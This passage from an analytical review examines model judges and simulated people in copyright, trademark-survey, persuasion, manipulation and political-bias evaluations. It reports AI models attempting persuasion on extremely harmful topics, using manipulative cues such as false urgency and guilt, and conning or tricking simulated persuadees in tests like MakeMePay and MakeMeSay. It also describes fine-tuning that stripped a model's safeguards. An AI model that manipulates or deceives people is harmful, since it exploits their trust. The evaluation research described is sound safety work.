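Scharrenberg and Sun then used PSALM on a small language model before and after training it on about 500 passages from old Dutch books, in translation. For English passages that they later tried to make the model forget, the average score for style and voice rose from 0.18 to 1.00. They interpret the increase as copying beyond memorised wording. But measures of literal overlap also rose to 1.00, so the model was reproducing the passages almost word for word, and a copied passage has the same style as the original.

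After "unlearning", a process meant to remove the passages from the model, exact copies disappeared and the other measures of overlap fell to about 0.15–0.20. But the style and voice scores remained at roughly 0.25–0.35, slightly above the model's starting scores, so some resemblance may have survived without literal copying.

### Court verdicts as a benchmark

None of these benchmarks contains court decisions. Verdicts would be difficult to use as training labels because a jury's finding that two works are not substantially similar does not show whether the jurors saw little resemblance or thought that only unprotected elements matched. In Sedlik's case, the trial judge inferred, for the extrinsic test, that the jury had found copying only of unprotected elements, while the appeals court treated the same verdict as a finding on the intrinsic test.

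A better benchmark would collect the judgments separately. Copyright lawyers could mark the protected elements in each pair of works, and a panel of ordinary observers could rate how similar the works seem. Auditors could then check a model's filtering against the lawyers' markings and its predicted reactions against the panel's ratings. The parties in the Mosaic litigation have also disputed whether an expert may rely on a model judge in court.

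### Surveys of consumer confusion

Trademark law has a more established way of measuring perception, the consumer survey. In the United States, trademark infringement generally depends on whether consumers are likely to be confused about who makes or endorses a product, and courts have accepted surveys as evidence of that confusion for decades.

A common survey format comes from a 1976 case in which Union Carbide, the maker of Eveready batteries, sued a company that sold lamps under the name Ever-Ready. Interviewers showed people a lamp and asked who put it out and what else that company made. Hardly anyone named Union Carbide, but more than half named its products, such as batteries, which showed that they confused the lamp's maker with Eveready's. Because the questions were open-ended, they did not suggest this connection to respondents.

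Modern surveys usually add a control group, which sees a similar product without the disputed feature. Suppose 27% of 200 people who see the disputed product name the claimant, compared with 12% of 200 people who see the control. Subtracting the control figure, which reflects guessing and the claimant's general fame, leaves a net confusion of 15%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Courts have often treated net confusion of around 15% or more as support for the claimant, and less than 10% as evidence against. The survey also has to sample the right people, usually those likely to buy the defendant's product.

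A company could use a language model to simulate 400 shoppers in a few minutes. The best-known evidence on simulated respondents comes from political surveys, not trademark disputes. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants and found that its answers reproduced many of the patterns in the participants' answers. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's answers came close to people's on average but varied much less. Its answers also changed with small changes to the prompt's wording and over a three-month period.

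Too little variation would be a serious flaw in a confusion survey, because confused consumers are usually a minority. In the example above, most people in both groups did not name the claimant. A model that always gave the most common answer would produce 0% confusion in each group and a net figure of zero, although the true figure is 15%. The model's training data may also include material about the brands, or even the lawsuit, so the model could correctly identify the maker of a product that would confuse a shopper. Before anyone relies on simulated shoppers, researchers should use them to repeat surveys that cannot have been in the model's training data, and compare the net confusion with the figure from real shoppers.

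## Persuasiveness

AI developers also use models in place of people to test whether an AI system can change someone's mind. This task is harder than that of a simulated shopper, who only has to name the maker of a lamp.

EU rules give developers a reason to measure persuasiveness. Developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to check their most capable models for several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*). Article 5 of the Act also bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only when a practice causes or is likely to cause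 significant harm (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

Neither rule is about persuasiveness alone. A chatbot that uses accurate evidence to convince people to get vaccinated is persuasive but not manipulative, while one that tries and fails to frighten a pensioner into a bad investment is still manipulative. A measure of persuasiveness can show how much a system affects people, but not whether it used an unlawful technique or whether the harm was significant.

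### Anthropic's study and its noisy ratings

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, participants rated their support for a claim, such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated", from 1 to 7. They then read an argument of about 250 words for the claim and rated their support again. The increase was the argument's persuasiveness score. People and several versions of Claude wrote arguments for 56 claims, and three participants read each argument. Claude 3 Opus's arguments scored about as well as those written by people. As a check, some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed.

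Anthropic also tried using models in place of the participants, but the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". It suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

A later reanalysis of the data, which Anthropic had released, suggested another explanation. Among pairs of participants who gave a claim the same initial rating and then read the same argument, one person's change of view barely predicted the other's. Three OpenAI models, given a participant's first rating and the argument, predicted the second rating nearly as well as another participant would have, though they tended to overestimate the change.

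Human ratings this noisy have a low noise ceiling, so even a perfect judge would correlate poorly with them. Suppose that the changes reported by two readers of the same argument have a correlation of 0.1. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of an average of three readers is:

(3 × 0.1) / (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.25

The ceiling is the square root of this, or 0.5. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 39 readers per argument.

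The reanalysis weakens Anthropic's evidence against model judges, but it is not good evidence that they work. Most participants changed their ratings by one point or not at all, which left little for a model to predict, and the ratings are too noisy to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. The Alternative Annotator Test would not help either, because almost every participant rated only one argument.

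What the judge has to predict also depends on what researchers mean by "persuasiveness". They use the word for which argument people find more convincing, how far an argument moves a reader's view, and whether a text tries to persuade at all. An argument can win a comparison because it pleases people who already agree with it, even if it changes no one's view.

### Which argument people prefer

Models do best at predicting preferences. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 people choose between paired arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 of the 50 pairs, so each pair received about 58 judgments. GPT-5 mini agreed with the majority on 72% of the pairs, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

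The gap between 72% and 56% exaggerates the model's lead, because the first figure measures agreement with the majority and the second measures agreement between two people. If two people agree 56% of the time, a typical person agrees with the majority at most about 67% of the time (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56). The model's lead over a typical person could therefore be as small as 5 percentage points, and with only 50 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 12 points.

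Bamberger and colleagues also used the Alternative Annotator Test, and report that the model matched or beat a left-out person 84.1% of the time, counting ties in the model's favour. A coin toss would tie with the left-out person half the time and beat them in about a third of the remaining cases, for a total of about 66%. The model is clearly better than a coin toss, but 84.1% is less impressive against that baseline.

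The study covered one topic and one judge. Its human agreement, an alpha of 0.118, is below the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend for their own test. Every model failed on persuasiveness in that test. Results are better for some narrower comparisons. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts on which of two written justifications was more persuasive (a kappa of 0.62).

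Another approach is to train a scorer on people's comparisons. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) describes a scorer that estimates which of two paraphrases uses more persuasive language. This can help detect whether a chatbot's wording has become pushier, but text that sounds persuasive may not persuade its readers.

### How far a view will move

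Predicting what people will do after reading a message is harder. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models*, found that models were "barely above random" at simulating such outcomes, but much better at writing persuasive messages.

Singh and colleagues found about 1.6 million pairs of companies' Twitter posts. The posts in each pair came from the same account within 45 days of each other and said nearly the same thing, but received very different numbers of likes. Since the sender, timing and meaning were roughly constant, the wording probably explains much of the difference. But a like is only weak evidence of persuasion, because people often like posts by brands they already buy.

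Training a model on real changes of opinion seems to help it judge persuasiveness. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the other person's view. They then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, from a baseline of 7.3. With leading commercial models, which were more persuasive to begin with, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

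The predictor must have tracked persuasiveness to some degree, because the people in these conversations changed their views more. But the gains are averages over thousands of conversations, so they do not show that the predictor could estimate how much one person's views would change.

### Simulated persuadees

Many developers and researchers avoid human participants by having one model try to persuade another. In Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues' *Persuade Me if You Can* (2025), a persuader and a persuadee exchange messages, and the persuader's score is the change in the persuadee's stated view. The method is cheap, and researchers can use it for topics on which persuading people would be unethical. Bozdag and colleagues report that their results are consistent with human assessments from earlier studies.

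The score also depends on which model is the persuadee. Bozdag and colleagues found that GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama 3.3 70B, although the two were about equally good at persuading. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models differ far more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade. Upgrading the persuadee could therefore make an unchanged chatbot look less persuasive.

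The results also depend on the persuadee's instructions. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, a model tried to get a persuadee to accept a harmless request. The persuadee accepted almost every time unless its prompt told it to resist. Another of their tests, about eating less meat, used an easily persuaded character and a stubborn one. Persuaders that ranked higher with one tended to rank lower with the other (a correlation of −0.30). Real audiences contain both kinds of people, but a developer who makes up the characters has no way of knowing the right mix.

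### Whether a text attempts to persuade

Researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and several universities avoid the problem of simulating belief by testing only whether a model tries to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as content "with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing, or changing" someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. The test, called the Attempt to Persuade Eval, instructs a model to argue for each of 600 statements, from harmless opinions about cake to calls for violence. Another model plays the user, and a model judge labels each message as an attempt or not.

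This question is much closer to a matter of fact, and people agree on it more. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, with a kappa of 0.57 among them. The judge, GPT-4o, matched their majority on 84% of the messages (a kappa of 0.66) and on 77% of those about the most harmful topics. The sample was chosen to include many unusual cases, which made it harder than the full set of conversations.

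The judge could not measure how hard a model was trying to persuade. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to write with a given strength of persuasion and asked the judge to identify that strength. It was right 86% of the time on the coarsest scale but only 2% of the time on a 100-level scale, where it tended to repeat a few answers, such as 85. The researchers therefore kept to a yes-or-no label.

Changing the judge had a moderate effect. Five judges labelled the same conversations on the most harmful topics, and the share they counted as attempts to persuade ranged from 56% to 65%. With a different model playing the user, the range was 57% to 74%. A regulator could not enforce a limit of, say, 60% without naming the judge and the simulated user.

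Much larger differences between models are still informative. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 extremely harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found attempt rates below 10% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. No plausible error by the judge would explain a gap that wide. But Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to 25% when it used more reasoning, so the settings have to be reported with the result.

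### Counting manipulative techniques

Researchers can also use a model judge to look for particular techniques, which is closer to the wording of Article 5. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one to search Gemini 3 Pro's messages for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. The messages came from conversations with real people about public policy. When they told Gemini to use such techniques, 30.3% of its messages contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, the figure was 8.8%.

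On public policy, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how much beliefs or behaviour changed, although the first group should have changed more if manipulative cues were persuasive. Both groups changed more than people who had only read information cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt in conversations that were already failing to persuade. Even so, the number of manipulative cues is a poor measure of their effect on people.

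The count could still be useful to a regulator as evidence of a prohibited technique, even if it can't establish the harm or likely harm that Article 5 also requires.

### Nine automated methods compared

In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues tested whether automated methods of measuring persuasiveness rank models in a similar order, as they should if they all measure the same ability. They adapted nine published methods to a common set-up and ran them on the same 15 models, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1 mini played every persuadee, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a method needed one.

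The last column of the table gives each method's rank correlation with general capability, which the researchers measured with tests of knowledge and instruction-following. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Method | What the model has to do | What determines the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
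| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Persuadee's stated view | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | Model judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Persuadee's stated intentions | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Scorer trained on human comparisons | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Win agreement to a harmless request | Model judge | 0.50 |
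| MakeMeSay | Trick the persuadee into saying a codeword | Whether it says the word without noticing | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the persuadee of a falsehood | Persuadee's answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a debate | Other debaters' answers | Not reported |

Benign Request grades the persuader's technique, while Subjective Opinion measures a reported change of view, even though the two methods look alike. The Benign Request score does not depend on whether the persuadee agrees. Its judge uses a five-point rubric from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), on which a persuader earns a 3 for offering reasoned arguments, responding to concerns and being flexible.

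Seven different models came first on at least one method. Across the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation between pairs of methods was only 0.25, and much of that agreement came from placing the smallest models near the bottom. The average was 0.35 among the 10 models the researchers ran on their own computers and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Another five frontier models might have given a different figure, but the code of practice is mainly about models of this kind.

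### Could noise explain the disagreement?

Two methods that measure the same thing will disagree if their scores are noisy. To check for this, Dementaviciute and colleagues repeatedly split each method's items into random halves and compared the scores from the two halves. Eight methods had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Mislead Debate's reliability was only 0.74, so the researchers left it out of most of the analysis. Its reliability was probably lower because they had limited the length of its messages.

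A standard correction then estimates how well two methods would agree if neither had any noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

For an observed correlation of 0.25 and reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.90, two of the lowest among the eight methods:

0.25 / √(0.82 × 0.90) ≈ 0.29

The average over all pairs also rose only to 0.29, even though the researchers made the correction as large as possible by using the low end of each reliability estimate. A common standard for two measures of the same thing is a correlation of 0.7. Noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.25 only if the methods had reliabilities of about 0.36, far below their actual reliabilities.

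The correction accounts only for random error. All the methods used the same persuadee and judge models, so any bias in those models would affect several methods at once. This would probably inflate the agreement between methods, so the true agreement may be even lower.

### Refusals

Some of the disagreement comes from models that refuse to take part. A refused attempt scored zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, so it ranked low on both. It ranked in the top two on four of the five methods that do not require manipulation. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

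Models also refuse indirectly, which is harder to detect. In False Claim, a model must write a paragraph supporting a falsehood. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the falsehood instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as instructed, it convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

If a corrected falsehood never convinces anyone, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score is about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that argued as instructed 88% of the time and convinced the persuadee in 63% of those cases would score 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol would score lower despite being the better persuader, because it is less willing to argue as instructed.

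When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the falsehood, False Claim's average correlation with the other methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This comparison is also imperfect, because models may be more willing to argue for falsehoods that are easier to believe. But it is strong evidence that the original score reflected both how well models could persuade and how willing they were to argue for a falsehood.

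The five methods that do not require manipulation agreed moderately with one another (0.56), while the three reliable methods that do require it hardly agreed at all (0.03). The difference could be chance, since there were so few methods and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 18 ways they had tried grouping them. If it is real, a developer could not substitute one manipulation test for another.

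### Experiments with people

Large experiments measure what the automated methods try to predict. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The control group matters because being asked twice may itself change people's answers.

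These averages are meaningful even though individual reactions are hard to predict, because averaging over many participants removes most of the individual noise. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of 2 points between models would be undetectable with three participants per model. With about 770 per model, the margin of error on that difference is 2 points.

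The study also found things that a judge could not learn from reading transcripts. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, so tests of single texts, such as Rewrite Text, probably understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

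A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. After coaching, which included practice against the AI, the debaters were still about 4 points behind. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, which suggests that its advantage came from supplying more information faster. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

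If AI systems persuade people by giving them information, the most persuasive systems may not be the most manipulative. Giving someone many accurate facts is hard to describe as a subliminal or deceptive technique, though giving them many inaccurate ones might qualify as deceptive.

Experiments on people have their own limits. Researchers can't ethically try to talk participants into terrorism or a ruinous investment, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements and small cash bonuses. Results also vary by subject and country. In their experiments with 10,101 people, AI influenced financial choices most and health choices least, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the 2025 study, writes in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear whether people would choose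 to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside an experiment.

### What a release decision can rest on

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know three things, each of which requires different evidence: how persuasive the model can be, how likely it is to manipulate, and how it affects people in the settings where they will use it.

A low score from a released model is weak evidence that it can't persuade people, because it may have refused to try. Developers can instead test a version that has not had its final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. The underlying ability matters because safeguards can fail. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rate on extremely harmful topics fell from between 9% and 39%, depending on the topic, to 2% or less. A developer that offers fine-tuning or publishes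 a model's weights should assume that some users will get the model's full persuasive ability.

Attempt rates are reasonable evidence of a model's willingness to persuade, because people can agree on what counts as an attempt and the judge model has passed a check against human judgments. The tests need to cover indirect refusals and several versions of the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on harmful topics fell to 75% when Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from their prompt, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

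At present, only a large enough experiment with people can show how a model affects them. Google reported no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's greater tendency to manipulate made it more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that on one measure the odds of changing someone's view had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out chance. A result like that should lead to a bigger experiment, since it is not evidence that the model is safe.

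Automated persuasion scores are still useful for deciding what to test on people. A developer can run several automated tests on every new version and investigate any sharp rise in scores. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that match the risk and reporting refusals separately. They also advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. A regulator who saw only Claude Fable 5.1's score of zero on MakeMeSay would not know that the model had never played the game.

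## Political slant

A chatbot's answers can favour one political side even when they aren't meant to persuade anyone. Under an executive order of July 2025, US government agencies may buy only language models developed to be politically neutral. AI companies mostly test for slant by using models as judges, while one large American study asked the public to judge it.

### The neutrality order

President Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments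 into a model's outputs unless the user asks for these judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem in time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued guidance in December 2025 on how agencies should apply the order. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), describes two levels of evidence.

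| Level | What the agency requests from the vendor |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model | An acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles |
| Enhanced, if the agency wants more | Training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made by a reseller |

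OMB's guidance lists bias tests only at the enhanced level, so a vendor may win a contract without submitting one. Its example of a suitable method is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which is how Anthropic tests its models. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Neither document makes compliance depend on what people perceive. The ban on building in partisan judgments depends on what the developer intended. Secretly instructing a model to favour one party would violate the ban even if no reader noticed, and a model might comply even if most readers found it slanted, provided the slant came from its training data by accident. The requirement that tools be "neutral" is closer to a test of perception, but neither document defines which readers count or how much slant is too much. Readers' reactions matter mainly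 through complaints, because OMB gave agencies until March 2026 to provide their staff with a way to report violations.

### Contract terms in 2026

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that the clause repeated the order's language about neutral tools and dogmas. A revised draft required models to be "developed and monitored" under the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

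The version that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October drops most of this. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and supply their documentation and testing methods on request. The government also reserves the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". This phrase concerns what a model writes rather than what its developer intended, so it makes perception more important. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people".

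Individual agencies have also put the guidance into effect. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the new purchasing rules. On 20 October, the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for requesting documents from vendors and for writing the principles into contracts, and each part of the department can adapt these templates to the risk of the purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

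### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published in November 2025, describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one essay for a policy and one against it. There are 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scores three qualities:

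- **Even-handedness:** whether the two responses are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether each response acknowledges counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to do what the user asked.

For even-handedness, the judge decides whether the first response is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair of responses passes if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, according to Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The test conditions differed, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be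 even-handed.

The score does not show which side got the better response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 6% of pairs, or about 81. The model has a small but consistent slant if the left-wing response was better in all 81, but no overall slant if each side did better in about half of them. An agency applying the neutrality order would need to know how the failures were split.

To check its judge, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade 250 pairs of responses from each model tested. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 94% of the time (a kappa of 0.76) and with OpenAI's GPT-5 92% of the time (a kappa of 0.55). The second kappa is much lower than the agreement rate because most pairs pass, which makes agreement by chance likely. For example, if Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each failed 10% of pairs, both would have failed only 6 of every 14 pairs that either failed.

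Anthropic reports that human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time, and concludes that models are more consistent than people. The 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people failed a pair. Kappa would be 0.17 if each person failed 10% of pairs, and 0.64 if each failed 30%. The 85% also measures how well people agree with each other, and Anthropic gives no figure for how well the model judge agrees with people, which we would need before using it in their place.

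Anthropic has continued to use the three measures. Its report on Claude Opus 4.5, released later that November, includes all of them.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) scores one response at a time. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: liberal and charged, liberal and neutral, neutral, conservative and neutral, and conservative and charged. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security and the economy, while the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

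The judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | What the response does |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeats and amplifies the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presents political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one side where several views are legitimate |
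| Political refusals | Declines a political question without a good reason |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

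OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT queries aren't about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate would also be too low if the judge missed subtle slant.

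OpenAI checked its judge against example answers that OpenAI had written to illustrate its own standards of objectivity. This check can show that the judge applies OpenAI's definition of objectivity, but not that the public would agree with it. OpenAI's account gives no figure for the judge's agreement with human raters or with another company's model.

### How Americans rated the answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford had Americans rate the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions, including whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, an average of about 250 for each model on each topic. People compared answers head to head without knowing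 which model had written them, so a company's reputation could not sway them.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw the most slant, and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models.

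People of different parties therefore disagreed more about how slanted the answers were than about which way they leaned. Partisanship alone can't explain why Democrats saw a bias towards their own side, because they had no obvious motive to see one. Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to the answers they considered unslanted.

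A rule based on these ratings would still need a method for combining them. Suppose Republicans rate an answer −0.4 and Democrats rate it −0.1, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). With equal numbers of each, the average is −0.25. The developer rewrites the answer, and both groups' ratings rise by 0.25. The average is now 0, but Republicans rate the answer −0.15 and Democrats rate it +0.15, so each party thinks it leans towards the other. The answer would pass a rule that requires the average rating to be neutral, but fail one that requires both parties to find it neutral.

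Perceived neutrality can also conflict with the order's other principle. Hall recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets had. Refusing to take sides can be a fault when the answer is clear. The study avoided this problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, so its results are weaker evidence of how people would react to plain statements of fact.

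### Even-handed by rubric, slanted to readers

The two kinds of measure gave opposite results for Grok. Anthropic's judge passed Grok 4 on 96% of pairs, one percentage point behind the leader, while Americans in the second survey rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Gemini did best on both. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and may have set up the models differently, but there are good reasons to expect such conflicts.

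One reason is that the tests ask models to do different things. Anthropic's test mostly asks for the case for one side and then the other, while the survey used open questions. A model could write equally strong essays for and against the death penalty, yet recommend abolition when a user asks what the country should do. An Alibaba model in the survey gave this kind of answer, saying that abolition "promotes fairness" without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. People saw the answer as left-leaning, but a perfect score for paired essays would not have revealed the problem.

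Comparing two responses also misses any slant they share. Suppose a model writes one essay for stricter border controls and one against, equally long and equally well sourced, and uses the term "undocumented immigrants" in both. A judge looking for differences would find none, but many Republicans would prefer "illegal immigrants" and might think that both essays lean left.

Even tests that involve no judge can give conflicting results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, and their answers were closest to those of left-wing members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. These models' questionnaire answers did not predict their votes. Two of them voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, so they seemed averse to change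 rather than left-wing.

The right measure depends on the question. An agency that wants to know whether its staff would get equal help with requests from either side should use paired prompts. If it is worried that the public will see an official chatbot as partisan, it needs ratings from the public. Anthropic's aims for Claude include both kinds of neutrality. One trait it has trained models towards, written in the model's voice, is answering so that someone "could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", and only readers can say whether a model does this.

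### Companies that grade their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI each used one of their own models as the main judge. Hall thinks a model may not detect a bias that it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust a company that evaluates its own models. He adds that his team found models' ratings of political bias often differed from Americans' perceptions of the same content.

Simple favouritism does not seem to be the main problem. Anthropic's judge ranked Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, and GPT-5's even-handedness scores correlated at 0.86 with Sonnet 4.5's. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only six models and Llama 4 scored far below the others. Two judges' scores would correlate strongly if both put Llama 4 well behind, even if they disagreed about the other five.

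The judges differed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, or in which one side's case was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds of pair. The two companies' models applied different standards of even-handedness despite having the same instructions, so a vendor with a model like Llama 4 would benefit from choosing GPT-5 as its judge.

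A second judge from a rival company guards against favouritism but not against errors that both judges share. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and Americans thought nearly all the models leaned the same way. If models also learn to treat left-leaning wording as neutral, judges from rival companies will miss the same slant and agree. A lean in a model's answers does not prove that its judgments lean too, so researchers have to test the judgments separately.

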